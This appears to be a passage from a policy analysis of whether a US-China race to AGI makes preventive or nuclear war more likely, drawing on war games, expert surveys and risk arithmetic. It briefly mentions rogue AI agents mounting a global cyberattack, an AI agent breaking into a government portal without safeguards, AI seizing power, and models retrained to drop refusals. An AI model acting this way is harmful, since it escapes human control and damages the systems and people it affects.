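In all these models, the modeller decides how much each outcome is worth, but in war games the players decide. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and AI companies such as Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI".

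During races in the game, players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Fighting also broke out earlier in some games, mostly over Taiwan, but it did not usually decide the outcome. Losing chip supplies slowed AI progress but did not stop it. Teams routinely spied on each other and commonly stole models or algorithms.

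The players who attacked were behind, which seems to conflict with Burdette and Demelash's view that whoever holds a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack. However, the game also gives reason to doubt that one country would win everything, since several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time.

Nobody has published a count of the attacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they happened "often", while Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says "sometimes". The findings rely on what three senior facilitators remembered when an independent specialist questioned them, and people tend to remember attacks better than negotiations. Still, running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

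In another tabletop exercise, players destroyed data centres with conventional missiles. The strikes eliminated much of the world's computing power, so each month of chip production in Taiwan was larger relative to what remained, and the island became more valuable to both sides. Few models of sabotage include this effect.

### Advising an imaginary president

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the U.S. president's senior national security advisers, receive news of a crisis and recommend a response. Girven says the exercises are meant to bring some structured experience to a policy field that is still largely speculative.

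*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Intelligence agencies first tell the players that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed the AGI threshold and asks for government support.

Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first recommended more aggressive responses, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They also gave more weight to options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

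This fits the theory that fear of a lasting shift in power drives leaders towards force. But it is weak evidence that belief in a decisive advantage causes the aggression, because players who already favoured a hard line may have found that belief easier to accept. "Aggressive" also covers much more than an attack. Many of the measures players discussed were domestic, such as investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data for AI laboratories.

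*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, covers four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. They also wanted a fast way to identify the attacker, because a wrong guess could lead the United States to retaliate against a country that had done nothing. The Medicare break-in suggests that quick identification could be hard.

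Neither scenario tests whether China would attack an American project, because all the decision-makers are American. RAND's Breakwater game (2026) is about instability between the two countries.

### How far players resemble leaders

Even when a war game includes a Chinese team, Americans usually play it. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game in which Americans playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one run by people and the other by AI. They backed down against the people, who seemed more willing to fight. But against the AI, which signalled that the US wanted to limit the confrontation, they attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion. The institute warns of mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that an opponent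 thinks as you do. Chinese leaders might have read the same signals differently.

Players also know that nobody will die and that the game will be over by the evening. This could make them more reckless than real leaders, who would have months to hesitate and could lose whole cities. It could also make them calmer, because they have not gone days without sleep and do not fear for their families. Researchers cannot tell from a game which effect is larger.

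The games, like the historical crises, are too few to show how often a rare event happens. Six runs without an attack would be consistent with a 39 per cent chance of an attack in each run. Forty-three games would give a much more precise estimate if someone had recorded every attack and the games were alike, but the players, companies and technologies varied.

Most important, the organisers decide what the AI can do. Players in Intelligence Rising know from the start that transformative AI is the subject of the game, and the advisers in Two Moonshots hear of a Chinese crash programme in the first briefing. Real leaders might spend months doubting that AGI was possible or that bombing a data centre would stop it. The games are therefore better evidence of what people do after they accept that a rival is about to win than of how likely leaders are to believe it. It would be more useful to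 give the same crisis to many groups, tell half of them that the rival's lead would last a year and the other half that it would be permanent, and count how many in each half chose to attack.

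## Whether speed or secrecy is the danger, and what could reduce it

The players in RAND's exercises who recommended riskier policies were reacting to the prospect of a lasting gap between the two countries. Fast progress doesn't necessarily create such a gap, because both countries can advance at a similar pace, and a large gap can also open when progress is slow.

Arguments about the race often run together four things: fast progress, rivalry, secrecy, and a large gap between leader and follower. None of them leads to war by itself. Britain is well behind the United States in AI, for example, but nobody expects it to bomb American data centres, because the two countries are allies. Each route to war depends on a different mix:

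| Route to war | Rivalry | Large gap | Fast progress | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | Necessary | Necessary, at least as an expectation | Usually adds to the motive | Not necessary |
| Fear of losing the nuclear deterrent | Necessary | Necessary in the relevant technology | Usually necessary, since a slow advance leaves time for countermeasures | Adds to the fear |
| First strike in a crisis | Necessary | Not necessary | Leaves less time to think | Adds to the fear |
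| Escalating sabotage | Necessary | Usually supplies the motive | Leaves less time to negotiate | Makes attacks harder to aim and to trace |

Secrecy matters least for preventive attack, because a commitment problem can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other. Opening up the laboratories would not remove that problem. Secrecy matters more in a crisis, when even two equally advanced countries can fear each other's first strike. They will fear it more if neither knows what the other's AI can do.

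Speed also affects the gap, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability and suggest that a country might gain a decisive advantage only by being far ahead, say at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China. If both climb one level a month, the gap is eight levels. If both climb two levels a month, it is 16. Faster progress therefore widens the gap unless the follower also catches up in less time, for instance by copying the leader's models sooner.

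### The case for a quick advance in the open

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have built or intend to do. The argument draws on the security dilemma, in which one country's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defence from offence. Kreps's example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI adds to the uncertainty because its progress is hard to observe and companies set much of the pace, so a rival might mistake a commercial decision for a national one.

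A faster advance would shorten this uncertain period, and Kreps expects AGI to make later crises safer. Governments could use it to forecast the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a proxy conflict would escalate. Each government could build its own simulations using agreed assumptions and formats, so that rivals would reach similar forecasts and be less likely to misread each other. Kreps does not expect them to share one AGI under the United Nations.

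This case depends on moderate transparency, meaning that governments and competing companies can follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress even if the designs stay secret. It also depends on full AGI being 15 to 30 years away. Counting from 2025, when the essay appeared, moving faster could mean reaching AGI in 2040 instead of 2055. That would still be much slower than the race that worries most other writers on this subject, and the argument gives little support for cutting a wait of three years to one.

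Kreps concedes that transparency creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that opens up may fall behind one that doesn't. China might keep its progress secret to gain an advantage in crisis planning or deception. Kreps hopes for gradual steps that each side can check, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use.

Even full transparency could make a preventive attack more likely, since it would show a rival when to strike. If both governments' simulations correctly showed that within two years China would be unable to resist American demands, they would remove the doubts that might otherwise have held China back from attacking. Kreps's argument applies much better to wars that begin with a misunderstanding.

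### The case that pace itself breeds crises

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Competition at that pace leads companies to cut corners on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months in the past, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks with one.

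The same pressure could affect armed forces, because a government that hesitates to automate risks falling behind one that doesn't. Brundage worries about a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on each side would react to one another and do serious damage before anyone understood what was happening. Brundage also fears "preemptive war", though most of the cases in the essay are preventive attacks.

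Comparisons with the Cold War do not reassure Brundage, because with AI the balance of power could change within weeks or months, and a government might believe it had very little time before a point of no return. The superpowers took years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build the diplomacy that supported them. They set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed one.

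Much of the danger in this account comes from rivalry, since a country with no competitors could advance quickly and still test its systems properly. Kreps and Brundage disagree less than they seem to. Kreps defends an advance that is fast and visible, while Brundage objects to unrestrained competition, which tends to be fast and secretive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speed and secrecy go together because a company or country in a race has good reason to hide its best ideas. If they are right, the fast, visible advance that Kreps recommends is unlikely without an agreement to support it.

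### How the two arguments have fared in 2026

Progress has followed Brundage's timetable more closely than Kreps's, and AI agents already do much of the engineering at leading laboratories. The transparency Kreps assumed exists only in part. Companies publish test results for the models they sell but keep their strongest models private.

The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal gives some support to both Brundage's and Kreps's concerns. The agent was run without the usual safeguards, which is the kind of risk Brundage associates with competition, and the Australian government didn't know about the break-in for months, which is what Kreps fears.

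The near-boarding of a Chinese ship fits Brundage's argument better, because the false report came from a military that was rushing to adopt AI. But the military was rushing to use existing AI, so slower progress towards AGI might not have prevented the error.

Neither incident grew into a crisis between the United States and China. The two governments also agreed in September to talk about AI despite its rapid progress, as Kreps might have hoped. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in February 2026, Mazarr judged that neither country was behaving as if a decisive moment were near. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest, in which spreading and applying AI mattered as much as having the best model.

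If Mazarr is right, fast progress alone has not created a strong motive for preventive attack, because neither side yet expects a large and lasting gap. That could change quickly, and one year without a war is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

### What the winner of a race would gain

A government might accept a greater risk of war if winning the race were valuable enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, argue that racing does not serve even the likely winner. By racing they mean acting mainly to reach AGI before others do, at some cost to safety. They begin with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume:

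| A country's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is the better choice in both columns. The two philosophers then lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, to reflect the added danger of catastrophe. This makes a race worse for everyone, but racing is still each country's better choice, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the prize being smaller than supporters of racing think. If a country that raced alone got 2.5 instead of 4, it would do better to hold back for as long as its rival did.

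Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why winning the race might bring a smaller advantage. A follower can train its own system on the answers that a leader's model gives to the public, and it may also be able to steal the model. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would reliably keep out a determined major power. Even a country that protected its models from theft would need factories and weapons to turn them into military dominance. However, AI that kept finding better ways to train AI could quickly create a large lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether this would happen.

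Poor security at American laboratories might reduce China's motive to attack, because China would have less need to bomb a laboratory if it could steal the model. But theft would also put dangerous systems in more hands, and criminals or smaller states might steal them too.

The winner of the race would also face many of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five largely independent catastrophic risks from AI, including preventive war and the risk that AI pursues goals its makers never intended and seizes power. Solving the technical problem of unintended goals would leave the other four risks. If each of the five had a 5 per cent chance of happening, solving that problem would reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 23 per cent to about 19 per cent. A settlement with China depends on negotiation and political consent, which faster AI research can't produce on demand.

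They are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, but they doubt that such certainty is justified. They also point out that each country's choice affects the other's. If American leaders decide to race because they assume China will, they could lead a hesitant China to race too.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

Governments might be able to weaken the motive to attack without slowing AI development. Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three strategies.

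"Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to succeed. A country can hide its data centres, harden them, build spares or shoot down incoming missiles. But it has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. Protection deters an attacker only if attacking is expensive. For example, a cyberattack that costs 1 and would gain the attacker 100 is worth trying at any chance of success above 1 per cent. The second half of the strategy, striking the rival's means of attack first, could start the war the strategy is meant to prevent.

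"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation. Nuclear weapons make that threat fairly believable against a massive missile attack, but much less so against a small act of sabotage that nobody can trace. Retaliation in kind may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for damage to the leader's. Putting data centres near cities could make a threat more believable, because an attack would seem more likely to escalate, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them away from cities.

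The "reassure and reward" approach makes peace more attractive. The United States might develop some AI jointly with China, be more open about its intentions, or deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that suspicious governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, because a one-time reward gives it no reason to keep its word afterwards.

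The strategies can interfere with one another. For example, a country can't protect its data centres from attack and also reassure rivals by leaving them vulnerable. Mueller therefore favours measures that help without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better methods of tracing attacks. Another recommendation is that the leading country should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. This would not slow its AI development, but AI companies have a strong reason to exaggerate when seeking investors, and they have more influence than the government over how people see AGI.

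### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller develop the protective approach in their AGI Rideout strategy, which borrows from the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and keep developing ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the transition unfolds and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or limit its pace.

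A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand. However, American resilience would mainly reduce American fears. It would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but China would still expect to lose just as much if the United States reached AGI first. China's motive to attack would weaken only if it had its own defences against American AI. The United States would have to tolerate those defences, which a government that wanted to dominate China would not do.

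Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The two countries would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, would watch each other's progress more closely, and would keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If it does, the motive for preventive attack would be fairly weak even without the proposal.

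Companies may resist spending on resilience if it slows them down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive AI strategy. This argument might more easily persuade people who want to win.

### Promises from a country that may soon dominate

The leader will find it hardest to make a believable promise about what it will do once it is far stronger. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show "restraint", which they define as choosing not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy. Every option has the two problems they see in any promise by a rising power: penalties for breaking it may no longer deter that power, and its motives may change.

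One approach is to send a costly signal, an action expensive enough to be more convincing than words. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the cost falls and whether it depends on keeping the promise:

| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | Everyone who sends the signal | Spending money to prepare troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | Everyone who sends the signal | Maintaining a base abroad |
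| Tied hands | Later | Only those who break the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible cost | Now | Everyone at first, but those who keep the promise recover it | Assets left with a third party |

Sunk costs usually distinguish sincere actors from insincere ones, but here they fail. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war, and dominating China would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. To avoid the war, a restrained government would spend up to 20 and an aggressive one up to 70, because it would also be protecting its chance to dominate China. China would learn nothing from the spending, since an aggressive government would match any amount a restrained one would spend. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

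Tying hands can work even if China doesn't learn which kind of government it faces. If the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded 50, even an aggressive government would keep it. But if AI raised the value of dominance to 500, the penalty would have to be ten times larger. A damaged reputation is unlikely to hurt that much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it, and other governments could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them.

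A reducible cost adds a material penalty for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States would have the use of the chips all along, so nobody would have to decide when to return the deposit. It would still be hard to agree on how many chips were enough. An American government with overwhelming power might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

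### How much reassurance would be enough

A promise does not have to be perfect to give a rival reason to wait. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival should wait if the chance of domination is less than the loss from a preventive war divided by the loss from domination. Suppose China would lose 20 units from a war and 100 from domination. It should wait as long as it thinks the chance of domination is below 20 per cent. The model assumes that a preventive war would remove the threat, which makes attacking look better than it probably is.

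Multiplying the probabilities of the three things a rival might doubt, and again treating them as independent, gives China's estimate:

| Advantage is possible | United States will get it | United States would use it | Chance of domination | China's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | Wait |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% | Attack |
| 90% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | Wait |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 24.3% | Attack |
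| 90% | 90% | 20% | 16.2% | Wait |

In the second row, technical progress alone pushes China past the threshold, and in the third a modest improvement in trust brings it back. As the United States gets closer to a decisive advantage, it has to become steadily more trustworthy to keep the peace. In a fast race it would have to do this within a year or two, while acting in ways that made it look less trustworthy. But if China would lose 80 instead of 20 in a war, the threshold would be 80 per cent and China should wait in every row.

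Leadership changes weaken long-term promises. Suppose the present American government is certainly restrained, but each presidential election has a 10 per cent chance of permanently replacing it with one that would dominate China if it could. The chance that an aggressive government is in power is 10 per cent after one election and 27 per cent after three. A promise that must last through three elections therefore fails the 20 per cent test, which gives a quick transition an advantage. A penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive government would solve the problem, because it would also restrain the new leaders. Patell and Guest add that regular diplomacy can renew old assurances, and that restraint may only have to last until the rival catches up.

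### Taking the option away

The United States could also try to make domination impossible, which would reassure China whoever was president. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI that can't design the most threatening weapons, or that refuses to do so even when the government asks.

Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. China would also need proof that every powerful American system it knew of would refuse, and that there were no others. That proof could quickly go out of date, since anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals. The model might also help build a successor without the same limits, or invent something for peaceful purposes that turned out to be useful in an attack. Limits strict enough to prevent all of this might rule out much beneficial research.

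Weapons could have built-in limits. Patell and Guest revive the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. It would have to detect a real attack even when its owner was trying to fool it into firing or an enemy was trying to keep it locked. A simpler version would shut down whenever it entered a particular country's airspace, so it would only need to detect its own location. Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large enough part of the arsenal, because the owner could still attack with its other weapons.

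Another proposal is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The closest precedent is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A mistake would be more dangerous with the switch, because a false alarm that disabled a country's defences could invite an attack, while sanctions restored by mistake do limited harm.

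Less ambitious steps could begin sooner. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a larger say before any first strike, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-driven strike might involve no troops and be over in an hour. Rules specifically for AI weapons could also backfire by convincing China that such weapons were close.

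Patell and Guest doubt that the available measures could completely reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure, which describes China better at present. That is a reason to start these measures early, before progress in AI removes the uncertainty.

### Limits that a rival could check

An agreement between the two countries could reduce the motive to attack if it kept the gap small and each could see that the other was complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that AI is a bad subject for such a treaty because civilian and military AI look alike, and because AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would learn far more than they needed to. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's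 tanks and aircraft, but inspectors of an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. They might discover weaknesses that would help their own country attack.

Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would use special chips, separate networks or digital watermarks to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join to gain access to markets and government help.

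Such a cartel might stop a country from mistaking a civilian drone for a weapon, but it would do less to reduce the fear of AGI. The system that frightened China might be a general model in a private American laboratory, with no military label because it had no military use yet. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel could work only if the first country to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage that let it eliminate its adversaries, because cheating would otherwise be too tempting. Their proposal therefore works only if the danger that most motivates a preventive attack is absent.

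Brundage is more hopeful about checking the most advanced projects, because they need huge numbers of chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could try to account for how a country uses its computing power and keep the unexplained remainder small. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and inspectors can account for 95. If training a dangerous model takes 20 units, the unexplained 5 are too few to train one. But if better algorithms reduce the requirement to 5, the same inspection can no longer rule out that someone is training such a model.

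Enforcement could create a new reason for attack. In extreme cases, Brundage would let a coalition threaten force against a country that broke the rules, and argues that this differs from preventive war because everyone would know the rules in advance. A country under attack might not care about the distinction, especially if it thought the inspectors had made a mistake.

None of these measures requires anyone to slow AI research, but they all take time. Past arms control agreements took years to negotiate, and their inspection methods took years to work out. According to Patell and Guest, chips that could enforce limits on what AI systems can do might also take several years to develop. Governments could have most of these measures in place before AGI if it arrives around 2040, as Kreps's estimate allows, but on Brundage's forecast they have about a year.

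## Whether the added war risk outweighs the shorter exposure

Governments may have to choose a pace for AI before those measures are ready. Simple arithmetic shows what someone has to believe to prefer a faster or slower pace.

### The break-even calculation

Let r be the yearly chance of nuclear war now, and r′ the yearly chance once advanced AI has lowered it. Bringing advanced AI forward by s years then reduces the total risk by s × (r − r′). If the race adds d to the yearly risk for w years, it increases the total risk by d × w. Adding yearly chances overstates the total, but only slightly at this scale.

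Suppose r is 1 per cent, r′ is 0.5 per cent, and acceleration brings AI in four years instead of nine. Saving five years reduces the total risk by 5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A four-year race outweighs that reduction if it adds more than 0.625 points a year, raising the yearly risk from 1 per cent to above 1.625 per cent.

This comparison is biased against the fast path because it assumes that the slow path adds no tension of its own. The two countries would still be rivals, and Kreps thinks a long, uncertain wait is itself dangerous. Suppose tension adds 0.3 points of risk a year for nine years on the slow path, or 2.7 in total, and 1 point a year for four years on the fast path, or 4 in total. The fast path then adds 1.3 points more than the slow path, but its shorter exposure reduces risk by 2.5 points, so it is still safer by 1.2 points.

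Once the slow path's tension counts, the race can add up to 1.3 points a year, about twice as much as before, without cancelling the gain. But modest changes to the inputs reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Points saved by shorter exposure | Extra points from tension on the fast path | Safer path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.3 | Fast, by 1.2 |
| AI lowers the yearly risk only to 0.8% | 1.0 | 1.3 | Slow, by 0.3 |
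| Acceleration saves two years, not five | 1.0 | 2.2 | Slow, by 1.2 |
| The race adds 1.5 points a year | 2.5 | 3.3 | Slow, by 0.8 |
| The slow path adds only 0.1 points a year | 2.5 | 3.1 | Slow, by 0.6 |
| The slow path adds 0.5 points a year | 2.5 | −0.5 | Fast, by 3.0 |
| AI ends the risk of nuclear war | 5.0 | 1.3 | Fast, by 3.7 |

### How likely nuclear war is now

The 1 per cent in the example is higher than most specialists would put it. In the largest survey so far, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spreading the answers evenly over the roughly 20 years to 2045 gives a yearly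 figure:

| Whose estimate | Chance by 2045 | Chance per year | Points saved by five years at half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 1% | 0.05% | 0.12 |
| Median expert | 5% | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| Median member of the US public | 10% | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| Expert at the upper quartile | 18.5% | 1.0% | 2.5 |

Only about a quarter of the experts gave an estimate as high as the example's. The experts' estimates also varied widely, and their lower quartile was 1 per cent, the same as the superforecasters' median.

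Other surveys asked about different events, so their figures are hard to compare. Seventy-nine security specialists surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent, or 2.2 per cent a year, but even a single bomb would have counted as an attack. No attack occurred in that period. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, and thought the yearly risk during the Cold War had been similar. In a 2022 tournament, experts' estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity worked out to a little over 0.1 per cent a year, and superforecasters' estimates to about half that.

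The level of r matters less than this spread suggests, because someone who thinks nuclear war is very unlikely will often expect a race to add little to the risk. If AI halves the risk and the race raises it by a fixed percentage, r drops out of the calculation. In the first version of the example, a race outweighs the gain if it makes each year more than 62.5 per cent riskier than today, whether the starting point is 1 per cent or 0.05 per cent. In the second version, where the slow path is 30 per cent riskier than today, the threshold is 130 per cent.

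But the two risks need not rise and fall together. A person might put r very low because they think nuclear deterrence works, but fear that AI could undermine it. For that person, d could be several times r.

### What the race might add

Nobody has measured d, but the survey by Williams and colleagues gives a rough way to think about Taiwan. The median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade the island by 2030, and would multiply the overall 5 per cent estimate of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3 if it did. This implies a risk of about 11.5 per cent with an invasion and about 3 per cent without one, so each extra percentage point on the chance of invasion adds about 0.09 points to the chance of nuclear catastrophe.

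On these figures, the race would cancel the experts' 0.6-point reduction in risk if it made an invasion about 7 percentage points more likely than on the slow path, for example 32 per cent instead of 25. With the superforecasters' answers, the increase would have to be about 11 points. Neither increase is large for a race that could convince China's leaders that time was running out. But a fast path might also make an invasion less likely, since both countries would still depend heavily on Taiwan's chips.

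The calculation is crude because it combines median answers from groups of different sizes, and only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers about how an invasion would change the risk. Williams and colleagues also warn against reading the answers as cause and effect. A world in which China invades Taiwan might be more dangerous for other reasons, such as a general breakdown in relations.

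The survey gives less support to the fear that AI will expose missile submarines. The median participant would not change their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe if submarines became easier to detect. That is reassuring about gradual improvements in sonar, but a rival able to find every submarine at once would be a much bigger change.

Estimates of sabotage don't settle the question either. Delaney's probabilities, combined with a one-in-ten chance that an unresolved confrontation becomes a nuclear war, imply a 1.7 per cent risk of such a war over the whole race. This is less than the 2.5-point reduction in risk from shorter exposure when r is 1 per cent, but almost three times the 0.6-point reduction on the median expert's estimate. Some of the war risk would exist on a slow path too, and Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely, which suggests a smaller figure.

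### Whether advanced AI would lower the risk

The saving also depends on r′, which forecasters have hardly studied. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Those forecasts cover every kind of accident and attack, so they don't provide a value for r′.

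AI could raise or lower nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and warns that AI may affect all three at once. Because the factors are multiplied, small changes in the same direction can have a large combined effect. A 20 per cent cut in each would roughly halve the risk, and a 20 per cent rise in each would increase it by 73 per cent.

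AI might help arms control inspectors, but it could also help a country build a bomb in secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models this contest. In one ten-year simulation, countries try to build a bomb at a constant rate of 5 per cent a year, while inspectors' tools improve in steps, in years three and seven. The risk late in the decade is higher if AI can give the bomb-builders more help before its usefulness levels off.

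Another difficulty is that AI might help only some of the countries at risk. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought Russia and NATO were the most likely source of a nuclear catastrophe, but they divided the risk fairly evenly among that rivalry, the United States and China, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. An AI system that helped Washington and Beijing avoid a war might do nothing to prevent one between India and Pakistan.

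Suppose the United States and China account for a fifth of the total risk, and AI halves only that fifth. The yearly risk then falls from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points over five years. This is less than the 1.3 points that tension adds in the example, so the slow path is safer.

However, the race also mainly affects the United States and China, which limits how much it can raise the total risk. To make the world 62.5 per cent riskier, the race would have to make nuclear war between the two about four times as likely. If AI would make every rivalry safer, a faster race can therefore still lower the total risk even if it greatly increases tension between them. But if AI would make only their rivalry safer, a 62.5 per cent increase in their own risk is enough to cancel the gain from shorter exposure.

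The answer also depends on how AI lowers the risk. AI could help rivals check agreements and avoid misunderstandings, which requires them to cooperate. It could also let the winner of the race disarm everyone else. That might bring r′ close to zero, but a rival would fight to prevent it, so anyone who relies on this outcome should also expect a larger d. The last row of the table, in which AI ends the risk while tension stays the same, therefore overstates the case for speed if the risk ends through domination.

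The benefits might also come years after AI arrives. If AI came five years sooner but governments accepted AI-assisted inspections only two years sooner, acceleration would shorten the exposure by only two years. A dangerous period just after AI arrives would occur whether AI came early or late, so it counts against speed only if arriving early makes it longer or more severe, for instance because countries have had less time to protect their command networks.

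### Lowering the risk without AI

Governments could lower the nuclear risk by ordinary means while they wait. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters about six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and reviews by each state of how a launch could happen by mistake. The median expert thought the six together would halve the risk, the same reduction as AI brings in the example. The median superforecaster expected a 42 per cent reduction.

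If these policies brought r down to 0.5 per cent and AI then halved it again, five fewer years of exposure would reduce the risk by only 1.25 percentage points. The extra tension would add 1.3 points, so the slow path would be slightly safer. But the same policies would probably reduce the race's added risk too, and if they halved it, the fast path would still be safer.

Governments may not adopt these measures anyway. The experts gave the communications network and the reviews about a 15 per cent chance each, rising to 25 per cent for the network and 30 per cent for the reviews if a non-profit group had $500 million to promote them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race leaves less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements, and makes reducing risk a lower priority. A race could therefore both add to r and keep it high.

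### The economic case for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most rigorous argument that faster progress is safer. They consider the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, from technology in general, not just AI. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, so moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the total risk there. Faster progress brings safety sooner if technology eventually becomes safe, but if it never does, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed.

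In their numerical example, the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and grows by 2 per cent a year. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress skips the danger of those years, which removes about 1.1 points of risk and raises the chance of long-run survival from 65 per cent to about 65.7 per cent. People living through it might still think the leap a mistake, because they would see the yearly risk jump.

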